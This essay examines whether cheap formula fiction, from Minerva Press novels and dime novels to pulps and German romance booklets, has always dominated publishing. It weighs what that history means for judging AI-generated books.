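# Has cheap genre fiction always been formulaic, and what does that mean for judging AI-written books?

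## What exactly is being claimed?

Genre fiction means novels that publishers sell by type, such as romance, crime, westerns, science fiction and horror. For more than two centuries, publishers have produced much of it quickly and sold it cheaply. Victorian publishers sold lurid serials known as penny dreadfuls, and pulp fiction is named after the rough paper used for American magazines. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now produce a whole novel in under an hour, and some authors use them to publish large numbers of books on Amazon. Critics call the result slop, a term for unwanted AI-generated content that spread in 2024. A common reply is that most cheap fiction was slop long before computers wrote any of it. That reply is called the baseline argument here because it uses the weak books people have always written as the baseline for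 judging machine-written ones.

The argument drew attention in 2026, after the publisher Hachette cancelled Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* on suspicion that AI had generated some of the text. Ballard said that an acquaintance who edited the earlier, self-published version had used AI. Discussing the case in *The Spectator*, the novelist Lionel Shriver remarked that most genres follow formulas, and commented: "Publishing has always been awash in human-generated slop. What's the difference?" Plated Lizard's *Sturgeon's Law and AI* (2025), an unsigned blog post, makes the argument historically: "Before AI, there was pulp fiction, and before that there were penny dreadfuls."

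The novelist Lincoln Michel accepts much of this history but doesn't find it reassuring. In Counter Craft's *Surf's Up in Slop City*, he grants that the parts of culture most at risk from AI are "the parts that were already slop", but he thinks "the danger of LLMs for literature remains their quantity, not their quality".

### Four steps

Said quickly, the baseline argument sounds like one observation about the past. It takes four claims to get to its conclusion:

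1. Most cheap fiction was formulaic.
2. A formulaic book is a weak book.
3. The share of weak books has stayed about the same over time.
4. AI will therefore change who or what writes the weak books, and leave their share where it was.

Each of these claims could be false even if the others are true. The claim that cheap fiction was formulaic is about the texts, and it would be false if the books turned out to be more varied than their reputation suggests. Shriver extends the charge to literary fiction, which she thinks also "follows identifiable rules of storytelling." If every novel follows a formula, the claim is true but doesn't distinguish cheap fiction from other fiction.

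The claim that formula makes a book weak is a value judgement, which publishing history can't establish. Gita Jackson criticises this claim in Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable*, a response to a February 2026 *New York Times* article about authors who generate romances with AI. The article described the genre as "reliant on formula", and Jackson mocks the implication that "romance novels don't have to be good" because their readers will accept anything with a happy ending.

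Shriver's word "always" implies that the share of junk has stayed stable. People usually support this claim with a point about memory. *We Overrate Books* (2026), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, describes buying a 1995 book by an admired cartoonist at a rummage sale and finding 250 pages of "mostly slop". The blogger reflects that the word "books" calls to mind only the classics, the top 0.01%. That is a good reason to distrust nostalgia, but it isn't evidence that the share has stayed constant. The blogger also thinks publishers in 2026 are choosier about what they print than they used to be. If so, the share of junk in print has fallen, and it could rise again.

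The forecast about AI depends on whatever kept the share of weak work steady in the past, if anything did, continuing to do so. Deni Ellis Béchard's *The Slop Cycle*, in Scientific American, gives a favorable version of the history, from the cheap printed chapbooks that followed Gutenberg's press to the five-cent cinemas of 1908, but says that slop now costs almost nothing to make, while other people have to sort through it. The forecast could also fail if AI writes better than the hacks it replaces, or if the range of quality narrows. In *Most novelists believe AI will 'entirely replace' their work*, the journalist Jonathan Margolis reports a professor's complaint that student essays used to run from substandard to outstanding and are now "all OK-ish". This is a single anecdote about essays, but it describes a change that would look like pure improvement if we counted only the weak work.

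Even if all four claims hold, the baseline argument answers only a complaint about the proportion of bad books, not one about their volume. If a market of 1,000 new novels, 900 of them weak, grows to 3,000 with 2,700 weak, the share of weak novels is still 90%. Anyone looking for a good book has 200 more to find, but also 1,800 more bad ones to sort through. Michel's objection is about volume. He recalls the science fiction magazines that were flooded with AI-written stories. The stories were bad and easy to turn down, but even quick rejections add up when there are thousands of them.

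It would also leave open what anyone should do. Max Read, in *Is ubiquitous A.I. writing "inevitable"?*, makes a parallel case about online journalism, where the pressure to publish fast and in bulk long predates AI. He admits that he is repeating a "boosterish" argument, but few boosters would welcome his conclusion that AI is "a big deal within a bigger deal" and that the remedy may lie in the platforms that reward volume. Matthew Claxton, in *Sci-Fi, Fantasy, and ChatGPT*, objects to the four steps' assumption that a weak human book and a weak AI book count the same. "Merely bad human writing still comes from recognizable human experience", he writes, and on that view replacing human writers with AI changes something even if the share of weak books stays the same.

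### What counts as formula

The usual starting point is "The Study of Literary Formulas", the opening chapter of the American scholar John Cawelti's 1976 book *Adventure, Mystery, and Romance*. It defines a formula as a pattern of storytelling conventions common to a very large number of works. Cawelti combines two older uses of the word. One is the stock description of a person or thing, such as Homer's swift-footed Achilles, the hot-tempered Irishman, or the eccentric detective with the remarkable mind. These descriptions belong to a particular time and place and can mean something else outside it. The other is the kind of stock plot found in manuals for beginning writers, such as boy meets girl, they misunderstand each other, boy gets girl. Such plots appear in many cultures and periods.

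A formula, in Cawelti's sense, combines a type of plot with characters, settings and conflicts that its audience already recognises. A western needs an exciting adventure plot as well as cowboys, outlaws, saloons and a conflict between law and lawlessness. Cawelti notes that adventure stories about plumbers are rare because the culture does not see plumbers as heroes.

Readers know what to expect from a genre because its books share conventions, and they can now search for those conventions when buying books online. Claxton counted well over 50,000 books on the reader-review site Goodreads under "enemies to lovers", a romance plot in which two enemies fall in love. As a working definition, a formula is a set of plot, character and style conventions that many books share and that readers expect.

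That definition does not depend on merit or popularity. Textbooks define the term more loosely. Macmillan Learning's glossary entry *Escape literature* includes happy endings and adds that formula literature "sells tremendously well". But Cawelti (1971), in *Notes toward an Aesthetic of Popular Culture*, had already identified a problem with linking formula to sales, because if designing a work to please were enough to make it popular, most pulp novels would have been as popular as Hitchcock's best films.

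Knežević (2016), in *As Time Passes Us By*, complains that Cawelti spent little time on how formulas change. This weakness matters for any comparison across two centuries, because a gothic novel of the 1790s and a mafia romance of 2025 might each follow its own formula closely and share almost no conventions.

Cheap fiction is genre fiction that publishers or authors produce quickly, in quantity and at low cost, to sell at a low price or by subscription. A thriller that took its author four years and sells in hardback is genre fiction but not cheap fiction. The baseline argument is about cheap fiction, though people who make it often end up talking about whole genres.

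They also tend to conflate following a formula, being industrially produced, and being bad. Formula is a property of the text, industrial production is a way of making it, and badness is a judgment of the result. Academic writing about slop often puts the three side by side. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand the term, summarizes the scholarship as describing material with little useful information, doubtful quality and "formulaic style". *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of these features separate, listing superficial competence without substance, the little effort needed to generate the material, and its capacity for mass production.

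Actual books show why the separation matters. Dorothy Sayers wrote detective stories to a strict formula, and Cawelti names her among the few who made a distinctive personal art of it, though he thought most such work had "little lasting interest or value". In the early 1700s, the hack writers of Grub Street, a London district of printers and cheap lodgings, quickly wrote whatever pamphlets, satires and political tracts would sell. They followed no single formula, and Defoe, Haywood and Swift wrote for the same market. The cartoonist's book from the rummage sale disappointed its buyer, but it wasn't a genre novel. Records of how a publisher organised its writers are therefore evidence of how the books were made, and judging the books still requires reading them.

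"Weak" also needs a definition. Readers gave *Shy Girl* a respectable 3.5 stars on Goodreads before the scandal. Economists tend to measure a book's quality by how much people use it, and critics by whether anyone will want it in fifty years. A disposable romance that thousands of people happily finish in an evening passes the economists' test but fails the critics'.

### What a share is a share of

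"Most books are weak" could be about titles, copies, money or hours of reading, and the answers can differ widely. In an invented market, 1,000 titles sell a total of one million copies in a year. Formula fiction makes up 30% of the titles and 70% of the copies. A formula novel costs $3 and takes four hours to read, any other book costs $15 and takes eight, and buyers finish what they buy.

| Measure | Formula fiction | Other books | Formula share |
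|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Copies | 700,000 | 300,000 | 70% |
| Money | $2.1 million | $4.5 million | 32% |
| Hours of reading | 2.8 million | 2.4 million | 54% |

One person can correctly say that formula fiction makes up less than a third of this market, and another that it makes up more than two thirds.

If someone then uploads 1,000 AI-written formula novels that sell ten copies each, formula fiction rises from 30% of titles to 65%, but its share of copies sold rises only slightly from 70%. Whether AI has changed the proportion of formula fiction in this market therefore depends on whether one counts titles or copies. Counting titles better reflects what a publisher's editor or a shopper scrolling through search results sees, while counting copies better reflects what most readers usually come across.

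Published figures mix these measures. Romance accounts for more than 20% of adult fiction print sales in the United States, not counting e-books, according to market data in a Slashdot summary of the *New York Times* article. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. The two figures can't be meaningfully compared, because the first is a share of sales and the second is a share of titles.

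Publishing more titles is also far easier than finding more readers. The *Times* profiled an author using the pen name Coral Hart, who said she had produced more than 200 romances with AI in a year and sold around 50,000 copies. Jackson calculated that this was about 250 copies a title. Michel doubted even that, and a publishing contact who checked an industry tracker told him that it listed seven books under the Hart name, with 37 sales in total. Hart has other pen names, so these figures don't disprove her claim. Her books also seem to be in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, which pays authors by pages read, so it is unclear what counts as a copy sold there.

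### Sturgeon's law

People who make the baseline argument often cite a figure, nearly always ninety per cent, which comes from the American science fiction writer and critic Theodore Sturgeon. By one recollection in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Sturgeon's Law*, he first made the remark in a lecture at New York University in 1951 or 1952. It became widely known after he repeated it at the 1953 World Science Fiction Convention. The SF Encyclopedia's *Sturgeon's Law* dates its first appearance in print to March 1958, but the dictionary quotes "ninety-percent of everything is crud" from the September 1957 issue of *Venture Science Fiction*, six months earlier.

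Sturgeon's word was "crud", which later retellings changed to "crap". He called the remark his Revelation. Two months earlier he had used the name "Sturgeon's Law" for a different saying, "Nothing Is Always Absolutely So", but by 1960 a reviewer had applied it to the ninety per cent remark, and the name has kept that meaning. The figure has changed in retelling too, and Ben Bova's 1994 writing manual gives it as ninety-five.

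Sturgeon wrote that he had spent twenty years defending science fiction against critics who presented its worst stories as typical. He replied that every field has about as much trash, and added that the best science fiction is as good as the best fiction anywhere. He wanted critics to compare the worst science fiction with the worst of other fields, and the best with the best. Anyone who applies Sturgeon's law to AI-written novels in the same spirit also has to point to AI novels that are as good as the best human ones.

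Sturgeon took his ninety per cent figure from critics and had not counted anything himself. In the 1957 text, the critics call science fiction ninety per cent crud, and he extends the figure to cars, cheeses and hairstyles. He calls the rest "the acceptable tithe which we each happen to like", so the good tenth differs from reader to reader. We can't tell from this whether the share of weak novels was the same in 1957 as in 1857, let alone whether it will stay the same when a machine can write a novel in 45 minutes.

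## How was cheap fiction made to formula before computers?

The publishers and writers of cheap fiction left instructions, letters and accounts that show how they worked. Their methods varied more than the word "formula" implies. Some publishers gave hired writers finished outlines, while others bought stories that resembled recent successes.

### Library novels and penny parts

William Lane, a London printer and bookseller, founded the Minerva Press in 1790 and became Britain's leading publisher of gothic and sentimental novels. Few readers could afford to buy new novels, so Lane promoted circulating libraries, which lent books to subscribers. According to Bruce Peel Special Collections' *Minerva Press Publications*, this greatly enlarged the market for his own books.

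No business archive of the firm survives. Historians work from catalogues, advertisements, prefaces and a few letters, so they know little about what Lane asked his authors for or how he dealt with them. Many of the authors were obscure women, and some published anonymously or under pen names. In the introduction to *Minerva's Gothics*, Elizabeth Neiman argues that they shared their formulaic conventions with the more respected novelists of the day. If so, Minerva's authors could learn the formula by reading other novels, and Lane didn't have to write it down.

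The formulas of the 1840s penny serials also spread by imitation. Eugène Sue's *Les Mystères de Paris*, a newspaper serial about crime and poverty in the city, was a sensation in 1842 and 1843. G. W. M. Reynolds began *The Mysteries of London* in 1844, and *The Dime Novel* (Kazanjian, 2014) lists other "mysteries" set in Berlin, New York and Lowell, Massachusetts, all published within five years of Sue's last instalment. Reynolds's readers bought the story in weekly penny parts, so the publisher could judge from sales whether to order more, and writers stretched a successful story for as long as it sold. Edward Lloyd, another London publisher, copied more blatantly, selling penny imitations of Dickens with titles such as *Oliver Twiss*.

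### Dime novels

The brothers Irwin and Erastus Beadle launched Beadle's Dime Novels in New York in 1860. Each book cost ten cents and ran to about a hundred pages. Kazanjian notes that a typical working-class wage was then six dollars a week, and that a sentimental novel cost one or two dollars. A magazine had serialised an earlier version of the first title, Ann S. Stephens's *Malaeska*, in 1839.

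Huck's *American Dime Novels on the German Market* (2012) reproduces the rules that Beadle sent to authors. The rules banned immoral characters and anything offensive to good taste, and required originality, a strong plot and correct English, but they didn't prescribe a particular plot. Huck treats them as a response to newspaper attacks on dime novels, so they are better evidence of how Beadle wanted the books to be seen than of how anyone wrote them.

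In 1892, the magazine editor Edward Bok described a visit to what he called a "literary factory" in a New York side street. It employed more than thirty people, mostly girls and women. They read newspapers and magazines that the firm bought by the pound from a junk dealer, and marked any unusual story of city life. Three male managers chose the best stories, and five women turned them into outlines. The chief manager then picked a writer for each outline from an address book of more than a hundred. Bok was astonished to find at least twenty authors of good literary reputation in the book. Kazanjian adds that writers who worked this way had to keep to a page limit, include plenty of sex and violence, and finish with a romantic resolution.

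Publishers could also use an author's name independently of the author. In the 1870s, the *New York Weekly* invented the name "Bertha M. Clay" for stories it pirated from the English novelist Charlotte M. Brame. Brame died in 1884, but Street & Smith, one of Beadle's competitors, went on publishing dime novels under that name for decades.

William Wallace Cook described the same business from the writer's side. He was a paymaster for a contracting firm in 1893, when he began selling stories to a large New York publisher of dime novels. (Black Gate's *Hit That Word Count! Reading The Fiction Factory by William Wallace Cook* lists Street & Smith among the many firms he worked for.) The publisher paid $100 for a 40,000-word story in its ten-cent series, or a quarter of a cent a word, and $50 for a shorter one in its five-cent series. It published the ten-cent stories under a pen name of its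 own.

An editor sent Cook newspaper clippings to use as plots. After reading his early attempts, the editor advised him to stop straining for unusual plots and take his incidents from the papers. But the same firm had turned down a sample chapter because the scene appeared in almost every old dime novel. The firm wanted familiar plots with fresh incidents.

In 1894 the firm moved Cook to romance serials, which men wrote under the name of an invented glamorous woman. His editor wrote bluntly that in the earlier serials the heroine went from the hero to the villain, then to a female villain, then briefly back to the hero, and so on to the end. He asked Cook for better scenes and paid $300 a serial. Cook sold the firm about 850,000 words that year, more than 16,000 a week, for $2,750, compared with the $1,200 a year he had earned in his old job.

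### Outlines, guidelines and house names

Edward Stratemeyer, who had written and edited for Street & Smith, set up his own business in the early 1900s to produce children's series. He planned each series, outlined each book and hired someone to write it for a flat fee. The writer gave up all rights, and the book came out under a house name, a pen name owned by the business. Mildred Wirt, a young journalist from Iowa, wrote the first Nancy Drew mystery this way for $125. It came out in 1930 under the name Carolyn Keene. The business kept that name on the books when another writer took over, so the children who read them had no way of knowing that the writer had changed.

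The American pulp magazines mostly didn't use outlines. Freelance writers sent in finished stories, and editors bought the ones they liked, often for about a cent a word. At that rate, a 6,000-word story might bring in $60, or nothing if every editor refused it. Because writers took that risk, a reliable formula was worth having. Magazines built around a single hero were closer to Stratemeyer's system. Street & Smith, for example, published the *Doc Savage* adventures under the house name Kenneth Robeson.

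Romance publishers later printed their requirements as public guidelines. Harlequin, the Canadian firm that bought the British publisher Mills & Boon in 1971, divides its romances into series, and the guidelines for each cover matters such as length, setting and how explicit the love scenes should be. Authors invent their own plots, which gives them more freedom than Wirt had, and they earn royalties, so they gain if a book sells well.

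German publishers combined several of these methods in the Heftroman, a booklet-length novel, usually about 64 pages, that newsagents sell in numbered series. Some early series were American imports. The Dresden publisher Alwin Eichler bought the rights to the Nick Carter detective stories and, Huck reports, published translations of 375 of the 819 originals with the American cover pictures. After the First World War, German writers produced their own series, many about detectives with names like Tom Shark and Frank Allan.

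Weiland (2017) studied crime booklets from between the wars in *„Von einem sensationellen Erlebnis zum anderen getrieben …“*, using the records of the boards that decided which booklets to ban as trash. For the *Frank Allan* series, the novelist Guido Kreutzer created the hero and the overall plan, and the publisher gave the other writers guidelines. They had to submit titles in advance so that no two wrote the same story. The publisher told the board that about fifty authors worked on the series, but later listed only 14. The publisher had a motive to inflate the number, because the board could ban an entire series if it judged the booklets to be a single work.

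Other publishers supplied raw material as well. Writers on the John Kling series received newspaper reports and reference books. The early Harry Piel booklets retold the films of the actor Harry Piel. The scripts had disappeared, so someone had to watch the films and take notes scene by scene.

A 48-page *Frank Allan* story paid its author between 50 and 120 marks, when an unskilled worker earned about 100 marks a month. The publisher usually got all the rights for that fee and could reprint the text for years, sometimes under a new title. Walther Kabel, who wrote the popular Harald Harst detective stories, was once short of money and thought his publisher might owe him reprint fees, but he had to ask a reader which books had come out under his name.

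This system still exists. According to Konle, Hilger and Jannidis in *On Character Perception and Plot Structure of German Romance Novels*, writers of today's romance booklets follow guidelines for each series. Publishers own some of the pseudonyms, and a whole series can appear under one name. Publishers also avoid revealing how old a text is, so a reader may be buying a reprint of a decades-old story. Cora, one of the main publishers, mostly translates and shortens novels from its parent company, Harlequin.

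### Lester Dent's plan for a pulp story

Lester Dent was the main author behind the Kenneth Robeson name and also sold many westerns, war stories and mysteries. In *Lester Dent's Pulp Paper Master Fiction Plot* (1936), he set out a plan for any 6,000-word pulp story and claimed that every story he had written with it had sold.

Dent tells writers to look, before they start writing, for a different murder method, a different thing for the villain to seek, a different location, and a menace that will hang over the hero. He says one of these would be nice and three would be "swell". He suggests listing ordinary murder methods until one of them prompts a variation. Scorpions, for instance, might suggest mosquitoes carrying deadly germs. But he warns against anything too outlandish.

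Dent then divides the story into four parts of 1,500 words each. In each of the first three, the hero meets more trouble, struggles against it, gets into a physical fight and runs into a surprise. In the last part, he is almost beaten, escapes by his own skill and clears up the mystery during a final fight. At the end of each part, Dent tells the writer to check that there is still suspense, that the menace is growing and that events are logical.

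In an invented example, the murderer uses dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide), which turns to gas in a sealed room and suffocates the victim without leaving a wound. The villain wants a player-piano roll, the punched paper that makes the piano play by itself. The setting is a seaside pier closed for the winter. The hero, Ida Marsh, repairs pianos, and the menace is that people who repair the pier's piano keep dying.

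| Part | What Dent requires | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Words 1 to 1,500 | Trouble at once, all the other characters, a fight, a surprise | Ida opens up the piano and finds the last repairman dead behind it. Her shout brings the pier's owner, his niece Lotte, the night watchman and a sheriff who arrives oddly fast. Later a masked man tries to grab the piano roll, and Ida fights him off. When she plays the roll, it isn't music. |
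| Words 1,501 to 3,000 | More trouble, a struggle, a fight, a surprise | The sheriff accuses Ida of the murder. She slips away with the roll and works out that the holes record a smuggler's accounts. Two men attack her under the pier, and she gets free. The last entries are payments to the sheriff. |
| Words 3,001 to 4,500 | More trouble, some progress, a fight, a surprise that goes badly for the hero | With the sheriff hunting her, Ida traces the dry ice to the pier's ice-cream store and corners the watchman there. After a fight, he manages to show her his badge. He is a federal agent, and while they were fighting someone took a roll from her bag. |
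| Words 4,501 to 6,000 | Near defeat, escape by the hero's own skill, a final fight, explanations, a last surprise, a closing line | The smuggler knocks out the agent and seals Ida in the piano room with a tub of dry ice. She pulls the rubber tubing out of the piano, pushes it through the keyhole and breathes through it while she works the hinges loose. Lotte is outside with a gun. Ida wrestles it away and explains the murders. The roll Lotte stole is an ordinary waltz. Ida bills the county for tuning. |

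Dent's plan sets how many fights and surprises there are and where they come, but it doesn't supply the piano, the dry ice or Lotte. It also can't make the parts fit together. The sheriff's quick arrival makes sense only because of the bribes that Ida discovers later, and the story needs a piano with rubber tubing in it from the beginning. Dent reminds the writer to be logical but gives no method for it. The writer also still has to produce 6,000 words that an editor will buy.

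The same plot outline would work for a western, with a ranch in place of the pier and a forged cattle brand in place of the piano roll, but not for a story without fights or one in which the hero fails. Anyone who read twenty stories written to the plan would know when to expect the next fight.

Dent's claim about his sales doesn't prove that the formula worked for others, because he was an experienced professional whom editors knew. According to one anecdote, almost 800 people wrote to thank him for their first sales, and he complained that he had created so much competition for himself.

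### Plotto

Dent offered a single plot for every story, whereas *Plotto* (Cook, 1928) lists numbered situations that a writer can combine in different ways. William Wallace Cook compiled it after three decades of writing to order. KAZU's *'Plotto'* (2012), a radio interview with the writer Paul Collins, gives the total as 1,462 plots, though many entries are single situations rather than whole plots.

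Cook's rule was that a situation arises when a purpose meets an obstacle. He used letters for characters, with A for the leading man, B for the leading woman and F-B for her father. One of his examples reads: "A, in love with B, is not favored by F-B, father of B." References before each entry direct the writer to situations that could lead up to it, and references after it to situations that could follow.

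Cook also provided a chart of "masterplots", each made of three clauses that describe the main character, the action and the outcome. His own demonstration goes like this:

1. He chooses three clauses from the chart. A person swayed by pretense takes on a false identity for some enterprise, and comes happily out of a serious entanglement.
2. A number beside the middle clause sends him to a group of situations. He picks one in which A and B are both pretenders and neither knows about the other.
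3. The references before that entry give him two earlier events. A poor clerk puts on a dress suit and has a fling in high society, and a poor woman who is pretending to be rich meets a wealthy man and falls in love.
4. Further references give him an ending. B loses a battle with her conscience and confesses, and A has to admit his real position in order to win her.

Cook observes that hiding both pretences from the reader until the end produces the plot of O. Henry's short story "Transients in Arcadia". He then swaps in other entries to get a crime story with a grim ending, in which B is a fugitive posing as a woman of fashion and A is the judge who falls in love with her.

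Cook's demonstration took more judgment than it appears to. The entry about the guilty conscience is about A, but Cook reassigned it to B. He also reordered the opening events and removed the situation he had started from. He already knew the story he wanted to produce. A writer without O. Henry's story to follow would face dozens of cross-references and have to judge which combination was worth writing.

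Cook told readers not to use the more specific entries in *Plotto* literally. In one, a young woman goes looking for work and ends up in a disreputable dance hall. Cook wanted the writer to treat the dance hall as a hint and invent an equivalent from experience. *Plotto* could supply a situation, but the writer still had to write the scenes and dialogue.

### How much one person could write

Cook probably wanted such a system because he wrote so much. Collins says in the KAZU interview that Cook wrote more than a book a week in 1910, and that people called him "the man who deforested Canada". By Cook's own count, he wrote over 500 five-cent novels for his main publisher in 18 years, as well as serials and magazine stories, and earned more than $35,000 from the firm. These novels were short, and each took three days to a week to write.

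Art Holcomb, in a guest post on a writing blog, says Dent wrote 159 novels in 16 years, or about ten a year, on top of his short stories.

Elisabeth von Aspern, who created the *Tom Shark* detective series, may have been faster than either of them. She told a collector that her contract required six manuscripts a month and that each took her two or three days. By her own account, which Weiland quotes, she wrote or dictated *Tom Shark* until midday, worked on longer novels in the afternoon, and spent her nights looking up foreign places in Baedeker travel guides. Her publisher worried at first that she would run out of ideas.

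Huck says the series ran to 566 issues. At six a month, one person could have written them all in just under eight years, and von Aspern said another author had replaced her for only four weeks. But the publisher told the censors the series had five authors, and markings in the booklets point to at least two regular contributors besides her. The work paid unusually well. Authors on the series could get a fixed 800 marks a month, about twice a bank clerk's salary and more than the 500 marks the young Bertolt Brecht had received from the publisher Ullstein in the mid-1920s.

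### Machines that wrote stories, mostly in stories

Writers imagined machines that could write long before anyone could build one. The magazine Outland describes several examples. The machine in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726) produces only broken sentences. In a comic story by Arthur C. Clarke, a Reverend Cabbage builds a steam-powered word processor to vary his sermons, but it falls apart after producing very little readable text.

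In Roald Dahl's "The Great Automatic Grammatizator", from a 1953 collection, an inventor sells fiction written by his machine, then pays established authors to stop writing and let him use their names. McCray cites the story in *What Is Authorship When Machines Can Write?* to show that people had worries like those about AI before AI existed. Since the nineteenth century, the publisher Street & Smith had been selling new books under the name of an author who didn't exist, but it had needed people to write them.

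Real machines were far from able to do this. In a 2026 *New Yorker* essay, which Longreads excerpts, Jill Lepore recounts more than seventy years of attempts to get machines to write. One attempt produced a book of French free verse, published in Montreal in 1964 and credited to an LGP-30 computer. One sentence translates as "The apple shapes the world, but the rain enhances the grapes." Researchers later built a program around *Plotto*, which suits a computer because its entries already have numbers and cross-references. But the entries are only brief summaries, so combining them produces only an outline of a story.

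### What publishers still had to pay for

Formula made stories quicker to plan and writers easier to replace, but each new story still cost money. Cook received $100 for a ten-cent novel, equal to the full cover price of 1,000 copies, and the publisher also had to pay for paper, printing and delivery.

Publishers avoided that cost when they could, usually by selling old text again. In April 1894 Cook's editor told him to stop writing for the ten-cent series because the firm was going to reprint earlier issues. The editor wanted to save money over the summer and had no complaint about Cook's work. German romance publishers do much the same today. Konle and colleagues note that some of the most successful series from Bastei and Kelter, Cora's two competitors, consist of novels first published between the 1960s and the 1990s.

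A new manuscript also needed approval from someone who would lose money if it failed. Late in 1894 Cook rushed the opening of another romance serial. The publisher rejected it as wildly improbable and gave the job to another writer, which cost Cook $300. Editors like his judged whether readers would buy the next instalment, and many weak stories passed. But most stories that no editor expected to sell never reached a newsstand, and publishers could issue only as many new stories as they were willing to pay for.

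## How much of publishing was cheap formula fiction, and did the share hold steady?

Testing the claim that the share of weak books has always been about the same would require comparing the amount of weak cheap fiction with the amount of all fiction. Nobody has counted the weak books. The closest substitutes are counts of the kinds of books people have in mind when they make this claim, such as library novels, dime novels, pulps and romances. Publishers often announced how many of these they sold, and bibliographers have tried to count all novels, but their figures rarely cover the same country in the same decade.

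### The best figures for each period

There is a very good count of new novels for Britain in the 1790s. James Raven, Peter Garside, Rainer Schöwerling and their colleagues listed every novel first published in the British Isles between 1770 and 1836. *Reassembling the English novel, 1789-1919* (Riddell and Betancourt, 2018) uses that list to give totals of 701 new novels for the 1790s and 778 for the following decade. At about 70 novels a year, a publisher needed only seven a year to account for a tenth of new titles. The number of the 701 that came from the Minerva Press is missing. Even that number wouldn't give the share of formula fiction, because more respected novelists used many of the same conventions.

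The complete lists stop in 1836. For later years, Riddell and Betancourt used a statistical model that combined the early lists with yearly counts of all books, the number of novels reviewed in a London literary magazine, and one expert's estimates for three years late in the century. They estimated that between 5,580 and 8,365 new novels were published in the 1890s. *Common Library 1.0* (2019), which describes a representative collection of Victorian novels, reports that yearly output rose tenfold between 1837 and 1901, while the population roughly doubled. If cheap fiction kept a constant share, its output must also have grown tenfold. That is possible, but the estimates don't separate cheap novels from the rest, so they can't confirm it.

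There are sales figures for American dime novels but no total for all publishing to compare them with. In 1864 the reviewer William Everett reported that Beadle had put five million dime books into circulation by April of that year. Northern Illinois University's *1864 to 1866*, a chapter of Albert Johannsen's history of the firm, quotes the full passage, which shows that only "half at least were novels". Nearly a third were songbooks, and the rest were handbooks, biographies and other books. That makes roughly 2.5 million novels in four years.

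The same chapter repeats a much bigger claim from Prentiss Ingraham, who wrote in 1901 that the first twenty dime novels alone had sold 4,352,000 copies in America by July 1865. If Everett's half is about right, those twenty titles would have had to sell nearly two million more copies in the fifteen months to July 1865, even if they accounted for every novel sold before that. One of the two figures is probably wrong, but we can't check which, because no exact publication records exist for any of the publishers, according to the encyclopedia article *Dime Novels*. Huck cites a later estimate of 10 million copies a year for New York's output, from an Oregon newspaper that was complaining in 1893 about a "flood" and had no reason to understate the number.

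Counts of pulp magazines are better, at least for titles. Mullen (1995), in *From Standard Magazines to Pulps and Big Slicks*, found 36 American magazines in a trade directory with data for 1920 that published only fiction or gave it about half their space. Of these, 23 (64%) were pulps. At the end of 1914 there had been only ten pulp-paper fiction magazines. Nevins, in *Pulp Market Share, 1922*, counts 35 pulp titles and 597 issues for that year, down from 37 titles in 1921. The two historians probably defined "pulp" differently, since a real jump from 23 titles to 37 in a single year is less likely.

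By 1935 publishers were putting out about 125 pulps a month, according to a letter to the *New York Times* from the pulp publisher A. A. Wyn. The blog Pulpflakes reprints the letter in *Pulp magazine statistics from a publisher*. Wyn was answering an editorial that had sneered at the pulps, and he wanted the industry to look important. He said it bought more than 100 million words a year, which would fill about 1,250 novels of 80,000 words each.

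The growth in titles is a poor guide to what people were reading. Hefner's *Black Mask and the Mysteries of Circulation* places the first great peak of pulp circulation just before the Depression, and Locke's *The Rise and Fall of Pulps* (2012) reports that circulations, page counts and cover prices all fell in the early 1930s. So although more than three times as many pulps were on sale in 1935 as in 1922, many of the older ones were selling fewer copies than in 1929. A figure for total pulp circulation is missing, so we can't tell what happened to readership overall.

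Publishers Weekly's *Romance and the Sales Keep Climbing* (2000) reports that romance made up 58.2% of the American market in 1999 for mass-market paperbacks, the small, cheap ones sold in supermarkets and airports. Publishers brought out about 2,523 romances that year. When hardcovers and larger paperbacks are included, romance's share of popular fiction falls to 38.8%. MPR News' *Who is reading romance novels?* (2016), a short public radio item, cites a figure from the research firm Nielsen that one in three fiction books sold was a romance. Nielsen defined romance broadly, including Amish love stories, erotic vampire fantasies and the novels of Nicholas Sparks.

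For 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, total fiction sales are again better documented than sales by genre. *NPD Books 2021 Recap US Books Unit Volume Reached 825.7 Million* (Price, 2022) reports that Americans bought 174 million print copies of adult fiction that year, but it does not break them down by genre. NPD's *Romance Is the Leading Growth Category for US Print Books This Year* (2022) allows a rough estimate for romance. It counts nearly 19 million print romances sold by early August 2022, 40% more than in the same months of 2021, which implies about 13.5 million for those months of 2021. If sales kept the same pace through December, the year's total was about 23 million, or 13% of adult fiction.

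The available figure for German romance booklets is a count, not a share of all publishing. Konle and colleagues put the number of series at about 60, each with a new issue every week. That makes around 3,000 issues a year, but an unknown number are reissues. One successful series consists of shortened versions of novels by Hedwig Courths-Mahler, who published most of her work between 1900 and 1940. A count of issues would treat each of these as a new romance.

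| Place and date | Best figure | What it is a share of | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1790s | 701 new novels in total | No share available | The Minerva Press's part of the 701 |
| United States, 1860–64 | About 2.5 million Beadle dime novels sold | No share available | Other publishers' sales, and all fiction sales |
| United States, 1920 | 23 pulps, or 64% | Titles of general and fiction magazines | Copies sold, and all books |
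| United States, 1999 | Romance, 58.2% | Mass-market paperback sales | How many of the romances were cheap series books |
| United States, 1999 | Romance, 38.8% | Popular fiction sales in all formats | The same |
| United States, 2021 | Romance, about 13% (estimate) | Print copies of adult fiction | E-books, and other genres |
| Germany, about 2023 | About 3,000 romance booklets a year | No share available | Reissues, copies sold, and all German novels |

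### Did the share stay the same?

The table doesn't show whether the share fell or held steady. The first figure, 64%, is for magazine titles, and the last, 13% a century later, is for printed books of one genre, so they don't show a decline. The blanks above and below them aren't evidence of stability either.

A fair test of whether the share held steady would need a continuous series that counts one kind of fiction the same way every year, as a share of the same total. No such series exists. Riddell and Betancourt's estimates run from 1789 to 1919, but they cover all new British novels and don't sort them by type. Locke's graph shows how many pulps an American newsstand could have carried in every year from 1895 to 1960, but it doesn't include their sales or any other fiction for comparison. The two series overlap for 25 years, but they cover different countries.

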